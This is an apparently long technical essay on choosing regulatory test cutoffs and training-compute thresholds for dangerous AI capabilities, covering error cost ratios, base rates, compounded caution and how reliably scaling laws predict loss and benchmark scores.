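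A regulator therefore can't justify a low cutoff just by showing that a miss would be terrible. The philosophers of risk Cranor and Shrader-Frechette argued in the 1990s that scientists should relax the usual 5% significance level when misses are far worse than false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this argument is incomplete because, in a field where nearly all the hypotheses are false, 5% may be right or too lenient even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

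They go further and call the base rate a stronger influence than R. In the formula the two multiply, so a tenfold rise in R exactly offsets a tenfold rise in the number of incapable models per capable one. A tenfold fall in the base rate has a larger effect, because it also raises the share of incapable models. When the share of capable models falls from 10% to 1%, the odds against capability rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99. The base rate can also be so close to zero that no plausible R would offset it. But R can be extreme too, and people who worry about catastrophe think it is.

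The choice of population can also hide a value judgement. Tuberculosis has been up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the country as a whole. Kaivanto and Steel point out that doctors who use the general cutoff on prisoners in effect place a lower value on prisoners' lives. A regulator who used one cutoff for every AI model would make a similar mistake if capable models were concentrated among those trained with the most compute, because the cutoff for that group should be lower.

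### A worked case with AI models

Suppose that a regulator must screen 1,000 models for the ability to break into well-defended computer systems, and that 100 of them have it. Each model takes a test. The scores of the incapable models follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of the capable models follow the same curve centred on d. A weak test has a d of 1, and a strong one has a d of 3. With curves of this shape the optimality condition gives a formula for the cutoff, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

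cutoff = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − b) / (b × R)]

For the weak test with equal costs (R = 1), the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the cutoff is 2.7, which very few models of either kind reach. At R = 9, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is 0.5, halfway between the peaks of the two curves.

| Test | Cost ratio | Cutoff | Capable models caught, of 100 | Incapable models flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
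| Weak (d = 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Weak (d = 1) | 9 | 0.5 | 69 | 278 |
| Strong (d = 3) | 1 | 2.2 | 78 | 12 |
| Strong (d = 3) | 9 | 1.5 | 93 | 60 |

With the weak test, regulators looking at the same scores could make very different decisions depending on R. A regulator who considers the two errors equally bad catches 4.5% of the capable models, while one who considers a miss nine times as bad catches 69% but also flags 31% of the rest. With the strong test, they catch 78% and 93%, and they would agree about most of the models.

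Suppose that R is 9, so one miss is as bad as nine false alarms. Without a test, the regulator could flag every model, which produces 900 false alarms, or flag none, which produces 100 misses, equivalent to 900 false alarms. With the right cutoff for R, the weak test reduces the total to the equivalent of about 555 false alarms, and the strong test reduces it to about 120. If the regulator uses the equal-cost cutoff instead, the totals are about 863 and 211, which adds the equivalent of 308 false alarms with the weak test and 91 with the strong one.

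On these figures, better evidence is often worth paying for. If the errors in separate tests were independent, averaging the scores from nine weak tests would be as good as using one strong test. Running the eight extra tests per model would save the equivalent of 435 false alarms across 1,000 models, so the regulator should buy them if they cost less per model than about four-tenths of the cost of a false alarm. In practice, averaging often helps less because the tests share a flaw, such as a limit on how long the model may work.

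Error costs always matter somewhat, however good the test becomes. Kaivanto and Steel show that a better test makes the balance between the two error rates less sensitive to R, but may also raise one of those rates. In the table, at equal costs, false alarms rise from 3 to 12 when the regulator switches to the strong test. This is because the weak test was so uninformative that the best policy was to flag almost nobody, whereas the strong test is informative enough to justify flagging more often. False alarms alone are therefore a misleading measure of whether the new test is an improvement.

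Testers need to check the base rate whenever they move a test from one set of models to another. Suppose they calibrated a test on a set in which half the models were capable, and a new model's score there corresponds to a 60% probability of being capable. If the new model comes from a population in which only 10% are capable, Elkan's formula for changing base rates reduces that probability to 14%. This is still above the bar for R = 9 but far below the bar for equal costs. The formula assumes that capable models have the same distribution of scores in both populations, and that incapable models do too. New training methods could break that assumption.

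Kaivanto and Steel also use the optimality condition in reverse, to find the cost ratio that would justify an existing cutoff. For a test with a d of 2 and the conventional 5% significance level, at which testers flag 5% of incapable models, the slope is 3.63. If 10% of the models are capable, this cutoff is justified when R is about 2.5, meaning a miss is about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% are capable, a miss must be 27 times as bad, and if half are capable, a false alarm must be 3.6 times as bad as a miss. The testers may not have had these ratios in mind, since most of them probably chose 5% because it is the convention.

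### Choosing a threshold when the onset is uncertain

A regulator who sets a compute threshold has to choose a number rather than answer yes or no. Setting it above the compute at which the capability appears leads to misses, and setting it below leads to false alarms.

In an invented example, a forecaster believes that the base-10 logarithm of the onset compute follows a normal distribution with a mean of 26.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The median estimate is then about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies within a factor of five of it, between 6 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

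Suppose that costs are linear: each factor of ten by which the threshold is too high costs R, and each factor of ten by which it is too low costs 1. Now imagine raising the threshold slightly. If the onset is already below it, the change makes the miss worse, at a rate of R. If the onset is above it, the change reduces the false alarm, at a rate of 1. Let q be the probability that the onset is below the threshold. Raising the threshold pays as long as q × R is less than 1 − q, so the regulator should stop when

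q = 1 / (1 + R)

The q-quantile is the point with probability q below it. The answer matches the yes-or-no rule because q is also the probability that a model trained with exactly the threshold amount has the capability. For R = 9, the regulator should choose the 10% quantile, which lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. This gives 26.5 − 1.28 × 0.7 = 25.6, which corresponds to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

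| Cost ratio | Chance that the onset is below the threshold | Best threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 25% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 9 | 10% | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 99 | 1% | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |

The top row might apply to an investor who will lose heavily if a model lacks a profitable ability, and so wants to be 90% sure that the training run is large enough. The investor's figure is more than 60 times the regulator's, although both rely on the same forecast. A person's *cost margin* is the distance between the middle estimate and the figure they adopt because of unequal costs. Here it is 0.9 factors of ten for both, downwards for the regulator and upwards for the investor.

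Other industries already choose quantiles this way. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of electricity grids that depend on wind and sun, where operators decide how much reserve power to hold and traders decide how much to bid. Each user's cost ratio determines which quantile of the forecast to use.

Measuring error in factors of ten, rather than on another scale, doesn't affect the answer. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out a result from earlier statisticians that the same quantile is best on any scale that preserves the order of the outcomes. A regulator could count the FLOP between the threshold and the onset, or the number of models that fall between them, and would still choose 4 × 10²⁵ at R = 9. But the simple rule requires both errors to be on the same scale, so it no longer applies if misses do damage in proportion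 to FLOP and false alarms in proportion to the number of models.

A reader can also use the table to work out the cost ratio that a given threshold implies. Lawmakers have used both 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The invented forecast gives a 24% chance that the onset is below 10²⁶, so that threshold suits a regulator who thinks a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. The chance that the onset is below 10²⁵ is only 1.6%, so that threshold suits a regulator who thinks a miss is about 60 times as bad. On this forecast, justifying a threshold ten times lower therefore takes a ratio about twenty times higher. A legislator who chose 10²⁵ might have weighed the errors that way or might have expected the capability to appear earlier, and one can't tell which from the threshold alone.

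### What a "best estimate" leaves unsaid

It is risky for a regulator to ask instead for the forecaster's best estimate and adjust it later, because a single figure already depends on some view of which errors matter. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the whole probability distribution as the forecast, and any single figure taken from it as a decision. The mean is best for someone whose losses grow with the square of the error, and the median for someone whose losses grow in proportion to the error's size.

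For the invented forecast, the median onset compute is 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The mean is about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly four times as high, because the possible values stretch much further above the median than below it. Many businesses judge forecasts by average percentage error, which divides the size of each error by the true value. An underestimate can never be off by more than 100% on that measure, but an overestimate has no upper limit, so forecasters score better on average by guessing low. Gneiting's formula gives a best guess of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the invented forecast. A forecaster who chose that figure purely to score well would report the same number as someone who thought a miss was 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

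Gneiting showed that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster ranks first, using three imaginary forecasters of a simulated, volatile daily asset price. The statistician knew how the prices were generated and always predicted the true mean. The optimist predicted 5 every day, and the pessimist predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist had a slightly smaller average absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97) and a far smaller percentage error. The optimist did best when the error was divided by the forecast instead of the true value. The statistician came first only on squared error, because the mean minimizes expected squared error but generally not the other three measures.

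He recommends that whoever commissions a forecast either disclose in advance how errors will count or ask for a particular feature of the distribution, such as the mean or the 10% quantile. A request for "a conservative estimate of the onset compute" does neither, so the forecaster has to guess the regulator's values. The forecaster can answer without guessing if the regulator instead asks for the amount of compute below which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of the onset. This also makes past answers checkable, since about one capability in ten should have appeared below the stated figure.

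### How the margin grows with uncertainty

With linear costs and a bell curve, the cost margin for a given cost ratio R is a fixed number of standard deviations. At R = 9 it is 1.28 standard deviations, so doubling the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.4 factors of ten doubles the margin from 0.9 to 1.8 factors of ten. The best threshold falls from 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the middle estimate, to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of it, even though the middle estimate and the cost ratio haven't changed.

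A wider distribution also changes the cost ratio that an existing threshold implies. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the chance that the onset is below 10²⁵ is 14%, and the implied cost ratio falls from about 60 to 6. Two people who agree about how bad the errors are may therefore judge that threshold differently. Someone who trusts extrapolations from small models may see it as extreme, while someone who distrusts them may see it as ordinary prudence. Funding better forecasts could bring them closer together in a way that arguing about the value of safety would not.

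Linear costs may be too simple. A threshold that is 100 times too high could do much more than twice the damage of one that is ten times too high, because the models that escape the rules are more powerful as well as more numerous. Statisticians often represent this with the *linex* (linear-exponential) loss function. Let x be the number of factors of ten by which the threshold exceeds the onset, so that x is negative when the threshold is too low. The loss is

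loss = e^(a × x) − a × x − 1

where a larger a means that misses become worse more quickly. The exponential term dominates when the threshold is too high, and the loss is almost a straight line when it is far too low. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best threshold lies a × s²/2 below the mean. The margin therefore grows with the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

With a standard deviation of 0.7, setting a at 3.66 gives the same threshold as before, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This value of a makes a threshold ten times too high about 13 times as bad as one ten times too low, and a threshold 100 times too high about 240 times as bad as one 100 times too low. Doubling the standard deviation now quadruples the margin, from 0.9 to 3.6 factors of ten, and lowers the threshold to 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a seventh of the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

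A regulator could take this as a reason for extreme caution or as a reason to doubt the formula. For hacking or weapons, the harm from a miss plausibly grows faster than linearly with its size. But the linex result depends heavily on the far tail of the distribution, where the forecaster has the least evidence. If the tail is somewhat thicker than a bell curve's, the expected loss can be infinite at every threshold, so the calculation can't recommend one. The linear rule is more stable because it needs only one quantile. The linex rule is most useful as a warning that uncertainty may justify a larger margin than the linear rule gives.

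According to the abstract of *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, when one error costs more than the other, the best single forecast is deliberately biased, and the best amount of bias changes as uncertainty rises and falls. A fixed safety factor, such as "always divide the estimate by ten", will therefore be too small when a new training method has just made the old scaling curves doubtful, and too large once forecasters have enough data on the new method.

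### Counting the same caution twice

These margins apply only if someone starts from an honest distribution and adjusts it once. Suppose the forecaster worries about misses, adopts R = 9, and reports the adjusted figure, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as "our estimate of the onset compute". The regulator, who also adopts R = 9, mistakes this for a middle estimate, lowers it by another 0.9 factors of ten, and sets the threshold at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

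The forecaster actually believes there is only a 0.5% chance that the onset is that low, so the threshold implies a cost ratio of about 190. Neither of them endorses that ratio, and both would probably call it excessive. If the developer then applies the same margin again in its own safety policy, the figure drops to 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the implied ratio exceeds 16,000, even though each of the three has acted prudently by its own standards.

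*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) found that the US Environmental Protection Agency compounded caution when it estimated the cancer risk from a chemical. The agency estimated emissions, then people's exposure, then the risk per unit of exposure, and it chose cautious assumptions at each step. For example, some estimates assumed that a person spent an entire life at the most polluted spot and never went indoors. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and analysts double each one, the final estimate is 32 times too high. Senior officials usually saw only the agency's final risk estimate.

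Forecasts of onset compute involve a similar chain, from compute to loss to test scores to real ability. If a forecaster halves the onset estimate five times, once for each doubtful step, the middle estimate falls from 3.2 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the halvings looks unreasonable by itself, but together they lower the estimate as much as the earlier cost ratio of 60 would, without anyone having to defend that ratio.

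Hidden caution can even increase the total risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a substance A that is twice as dangerous as a substance B. If analysts overestimate A's danger by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and officials will concentrate on the wrong one. The exaggeration also tends to be greatest where the evidence is weakest, so a regulator with a limited number of testers could neglect a capability that forecasters understand well in favour of a less likely one that they understand badly. And once officials realise the estimates are too high, some will discount them by amounts the forecasters don't know.

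Their solution is to separate assessing a risk from deciding how to manage it. Scientists should report the range of estimates and the probability that each is correct, and policymakers should act on the probability-weighted average. Suppose a chemical's cancer risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000. The weighted average is about 2 in 100,000, roughly a fifth of the 1 in 10,000 that the EPA would have used. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, officials should put a higher value on preventing it without changing the probability.

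For a yes-or-no claim about a model, the weighted average is the p in the rule p > 1/(1 + R), so this advice applies directly. For a compute threshold, the regulator needs to know the 10% or 1% quantile, which an average doesn't provide. The forecaster should therefore publish the whole distribution, or at least several quantiles.

A regulator has one good reason to subtract more than the forecaster's distribution seems to justify, which is that forecasters may be overconfident. A regulator who believes that the true standard deviation is 1.4 rather than 0.7 will choose 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at R = 9, the same figure that came from counting the costs twice. But this choice rests on a claim about the evidence, which others can check by looking at how often past onsets fell outside the forecasters' stated ranges. If those ranges were about right, the regulator should remove the extra margin.

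Adding the cost margin once, in public, also makes the threshold easier to revise. Suppose the regulator has announced an R of 9, and a year later better training methods lower the forecast's mean from 26.5 to 26.0 while the standard deviation stays at 0.7. The threshold moves from 4 × 10²⁵ to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody has to argue again about how bad a miss would be. Critics who think the new threshold is too low can say whether they object to the forecast or to the value of R.

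## How far task performance can be predicted from smaller training runs

The right margin depends on how uncertain the forecast is, and the standard deviation of 0.7 in the threshold example was invented. Researchers measure real forecast errors by comparing scaling extrapolations with the results of larger runs. Short extrapolations predict pretraining loss well, but long ones are uncertain even for loss. Test scores follow much less regular trends than loss does.

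### Predicting the loss of a larger run

The usual formula for loss comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. It adds a floor, a term that shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and a term that shrinks with more training data. Because these terms are simply added, the formula implies that extra data lowers a small model's loss by as much as a large model's. In *Skaling*, researchers at Meta show instead that enlarging the model and the data together helps more than the separate effects would suggest. Their formula raises the sum of the two shrinking terms to an extra power, which they estimate from the runs, and it reduces to the Chinchilla formula when that power is 1.

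They sorted about 400 training runs into 14 groups by the ratio of training tokens to parameters. They set aside the eight runs in each group that used the most compute and fitted both formulas to the rest. This gave the average errors mentioned earlier, 0.60% for the new formula and 2.3% for the older one. The older formula's error was largest, at 3.47%, for ratios near the optimum, which a cost-conscious developer would choose. For those ratios, fitting a separate simple curve to each ratio gave a slightly smaller error than the new formula (0.77% against 0.88%), so a developer who always uses one ratio may not need the new formula.

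Results vary more when the predicted run is further from the runs used to fit the formula. The researchers used a second grid of their own to predict three runs of about 10²² FLOP, roughly ten times the largest run in the grid. The new formula was off by 0.70% and the older one by 5.17%. But on seven runs beyond the edge of the first grid, the new formula had almost no advantage, with an error of 2.31% compared with 2.46% for the older one. The older formula had accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss inside both grids, so a close fit to existing runs did not rule out a 5% error outside them.

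These runs are also small by current standards. The largest in the first grid used 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is more than 2,000 times higher. A developer can fit curves to its own larger runs, but an outside forecaster usually has to start from public data like these.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues used even smaller models, with 4 million to 34 million parameters, to successfully predict the loss of models with 268 million. That extrapolation spans about one order of magnitude in model size, or nearly two in compute if the data grow in proportion. Over longer extrapolations, sampling error dominates because the estimated floor on loss depends heavily on which runs are in the sample.

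Their success also took a lot of tuning. Before each run, a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law appeared but extrapolated badly, and with 256 its predictions were accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

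### Two curves through the same five points

Suppose a forecaster has five small runs and fits two curves to them, one with a loss floor of 1.00 and one with a floor of 1.50. With C measured in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, the curves are

low floor: L = 1.00 + 1.410 × C^(−0.086)

high floor: L = 1.50 + 0.915 × C^(−0.122)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Measured loss | Low-floor curve | High-floor curve |
|---|---|---|---|
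| 10¹⁸ | 3.100 | 3.095 | 3.105 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.896 | 2.898 | 2.895 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.715 | 2.719 | 2.712 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.555 | 2.557 | 2.553 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.412 | 2.410 | 2.415 |
| 10²¹ | no run yet | 2.157 | 2.191 |
| 10²² | no run yet | 1.949 | 2.022 |

Both curves pass within 0.005 of every measured loss, so the five runs give no good reason to prefer either. On the invented test used earlier, where scores climb steeply around a loss of 2.00, the low-floor and high-floor forecasts are close at 10²¹ FLOP (38% and 35%) but further apart at 10²² FLOP (72% and 58%). If 60% marks real competence, the onset compute is about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP on the low-floor curve and about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP on the high-floor curve. For a model trained with 10²² FLOP, reporting only the low-floor curve risks a false alarm, and reporting only the high-floor curve risks a miss.

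The forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two curves. If they seem equally likely, the larger model has a 50% chance of being competent. That is high enough for a regulator with a cost ratio of 9 to require tests, but too low for an investor with a cost ratio of 1/4 to go ahead.

They could also do a sixth run at 10²¹ FLOP, where the curves differ by 0.034, about seven times the largest fitting error. If well tuned, that run would probably show which curve fits better. It would use about seven times as much compute as the first five runs together, but only a tenth as much as the run they are trying to predict.

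Curves that fit the same training runs almost equally well can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial set of training runs and searched for every curve whose fitting error was within 1% of the best possible. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most pessimistic curve implied about 75 times as much compute for the same loss as the most optimistic one.

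They also applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of real runs, then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the result. The gap between the extremes ranged from 14-fold to 146-fold. Some of this gap arises because the procedure often stops short of the best fit, but the artificial example shows that a better search would not always remove it. A 75-fold gap is nearly two factors of ten, so the invented standard deviation of 0.7 may not have been excessive for a forecast over that distance.

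Long extrapolations can still succeed. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, Will Held and the Marin Community, who released the Delphi family of models, titled their 2026 report *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. But the Delphi runs were one of the four sets that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined, and even the smallest of the four gaps was 14-fold. A successful forecast is evidence for the curve that produced it, though many other curves may have fitted the small runs equally well.

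An assumption about the loss floor can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range. The older design appeared to overtake the newer one at sizes beyond their tests if they let each design have its own floor, but not if they assumed a shared floor. They recommended the newer design, partly because it did better near the sizes they tested, where the curves are most reliable.

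### From loss to test scores

The debate about predicting abilities began in 2022, when Jason Wei and other researchers described abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors replied that the scoring could produce such jumps even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of tasks it completes rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

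Researchers now know that partial credit smooths out some jumps but not all. More recently, they have asked how many tasks are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), scores closely followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, alternately rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

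The researchers got the 39% by classifying the shapes of existing results instead of predicting new ones, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. An S-shaped curve may also suit some of the tasks with sudden jumps. Still, a forecaster who has only small models may be unable to tell which kind a new task will turn out to be.

Small changes in the set-up also altered the trends. For example, which training data looked best depended on the kind of text the researchers used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code.

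A comparison of ten tasks that two research groups had both used found clearly different trends in three of them. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results but improved smoothly in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and prompts, and one had offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed a trend, but the other's did not because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

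Forecasts can be more accurate when they extrapolate over a small increase in compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* predicted scores directly from compute, with an average error below three percentage points on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit. That range is less than one order of magnitude, and the method needs small models that already score above chance.

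Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead of using a fixed formula. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 pieces of text, and predicts scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The researchers attribute about 90% of the improvement to replacing the formula with a network that learns from earlier scores, and the rest to the probabilities. The network also predicted well for models up to 12 times larger than any in its training data, and for tasks that were not in that data.

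This helps a developer deciding whether to continue a run or how soon to prepare safeguards. It is less useful to a regulator setting a compute threshold, who needs a forecast before the run starts. The network also covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers, which are very different from a task like breaking into a company's computers.

### How the analyst's choices favour one error

The choices an analyst makes before publishing a curve can matter more than the data. The 2020 scaling paper by Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should enlarge their models much faster than their data, while the Chinchilla paper concluded that both should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the conflict to details such as which parameters to count and how to adjust the learning rate, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) recount in *(Mis)Fitting*. Their survey of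 51 scaling papers found that most did not report any meaningful check of their laws, and that there was no agreement on how far a law can be extended.

The form of the curve matters most for forecasts far beyond the data. A formula with a high loss floor makes misses more likely, because it implies that progress will soon level off, while a low floor makes false alarms more likely. The new formula in *Skaling* gave lower floors than the Chinchilla formula, in one case 0.03 instead of 0.45. The researchers don't take the 0.03 literally, since none of their runs came near the floor. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that small changes in the data can greatly shift the fitted parameters while barely moving the curve near the data.

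Extending a flat line through test scores from models that are still near chance will miss a sharp improvement if one follows. Extending the steep middle of an S-curve produces a false alarm when scores level off. High stakes are not evidence for either formula, but they are a good reason to pay for a training run that would distinguish between them, and to publish both formulas until that run is done.

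The range of runs included in a fit can determine its result. When Li and colleagues fitted only runs with at most 18 training tokens per parameter, their estimate of the best ratio for large models was below 18. When they fitted only runs with at least 22, the estimate was above 22. If the range stops at small models, the forecast is more likely to miss abilities that appear late. A regulator who fears such a miss may reasonably insist on larger runs, because these add evidence. But an analyst who trims the range after seeing the forecast, to make it more or less alarming, is substituting a fear or a wish for evidence.

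Stakes matter more in the choice of metric, because the metric defines what the forecast is about. All-or-nothing scoring makes misses more likely, because small models score close to zero until shortly before they succeed. Partial credit makes false alarms more likely if readers take it for success, because the model that gets 70% of steps right still finishes only 3% of the ten-step tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a related argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that accuracy is hard to predict because it reflects only the model's top answer.

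If the harm requires a finished attack, the analyst should forecast finished attacks, but can do so by extrapolating the success rate per step and converting it into a success rate for whole attacks. This is a choice of method, and Douglas argued that the consequences of error can legitimately influence such choices. The choice doesn't bias anyone's beliefs as long as the report explains what the score measures.

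Analysts also have to decide which runs to drop. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because their scores were too noisy. This is statistically sensible, but it means the method cannot forecast an ability that small models lack. In the worked example, all five small runs would score within two points of chance, so the analyst would have to drop every one and report "no forecast". A reader who takes that to mean "no ability" may miss an ability that the larger model turns out to have.

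Badly tuned small models cause a different problem because their losses are too high. If an analyst includes them and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, the line will be too steep and will overpredict the performance of large models, which makes a false alarm more likely. A curve with a floor may instead level off too early, which makes a miss more likely. Because these models can push the forecast either way, an analyst could easily keep or drop them to suit a preference. As with test standards, the safeguard is to set the rule for including them in advance and publish the results with and without them.

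### How wide an interval to report

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes a single predicted figure as too risky a basis for expensive training decisions. An interval is better, but bootstrapping, a common way to calculate one, makes it too narrow. It involves repeatedly resampling the existing runs, refitting the curve each time and reporting the spread. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this captures uncertainty about the curve but leaves out how far a new run may land from it. Its alternative, conformal prediction, sets the interval using the size of the curve's errors on runs left out of the fit. Those runs have to lie in the direction of the forecast, so an analyst predicting larger models should calibrate on the largest ones available.

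An interval that is too narrow causes more of whichever error a reader most wants to avoid, a miss or a false alarm, because each reader relies on one end of the interval as a safety margin. A regulator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm uses the 10% quantile of the onset compute, which is the lower end of an 80% interval. For a test score, the same regulator uses the 90% quantile, which is the upper end. An investor who weighs the two errors the opposite way uses the other end in each case.

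An analyst may therefore let the stakes guide which intervals to publish. For example, a regulator with a cost ratio of 99 needs the 1% quantile, so a 98% interval is worth including. But the stakes must not affect how often an interval with a given label contains the true score, and anyone can check this later. Hu and colleagues' 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructed 95% intervals for scores on public benchmarks, and nearly all of them contained the true score. The width of these intervals came mostly from the natural scatter of scores, not from uncertainty about the curve, so adding more models to the fit would narrow them only a little.

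Good coverage on past models does not guarantee good coverage on future ones, because this kind of calibration assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones. That assumption becomes doubtful when developers change their data or training methods between the small runs and the large one.

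## Capability that a training compute figure leaves out

A training compute figure doesn't measure the quality of the developer's data and methods, what reinforcement learning added after pretraining, how much computation the model uses while it answers, or how hard a tester worked to draw out its abilities. Improvements in any of these raise what a model can do without raising its pretraining compute, so forecasts that leave them out tend to underestimate capability. Some well-known forecasts would still have overestimated it.

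### Better training methods

To measure progress over several years, researchers need a scale that outlasts individual tests. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, released two years later, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and the test could no longer show how much better the newer model was.

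Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by joining many tests together. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the tests, the fit can compare an old model with a new one even if they never sat the same test. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

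The formula contains no term for compute, so the researchers could then ask how much compute a given level of capability requires as methods improve. They estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. The compute it requires falls by nearly 0.8 orders of magnitude each year, almost as much as the cost margin of 0.9 in the earlier example with a cost ratio of 9.

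Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with this. 机器之心 reports that some of the 2026 Claude models that McCandlish said took less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, and that many took far less. Anyone who expected record-breaking models to use a record amount of compute would have missed them.

A single rate for all abilities is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their scale predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If developers concentrate on code, the onset compute may therefore fall faster than average for hacking and more slowly for other abilities.

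### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and a developer can include it in the total. But it improves a model in a different way from pretraining and hardly changes the pretraining loss. Kaplan's article compares several models on a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of Ho and colleagues and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A Japanese technology site reproduces the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

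| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same thing on a smaller scale. They had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster using loss alone would have predicted nearly the same score for all three.

These gaps don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because o1 and o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that developers adopted heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation at the time of use within the same few months. The records of past models can't cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

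Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress happens outside pretraining. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. At equal base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points for each year later a model was released (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of that pace would have continued even if pretraining loss had not improved. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

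Adding this gain to the sixfold one would be a mistake, because it would probably count some of the same progress twice. Ho and colleagues based their estimate on benchmark scores, which reflect reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining. A forecaster should use either one correction for everything or a separate correction for each step.

Separate corrections could work if reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce steady "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps. On such a curve, each equal gain requires multiplying the total training so far by the same factor. The forecaster would then need to know how much reinforcement learning the developer plans, which the pretraining budget doesn't show.

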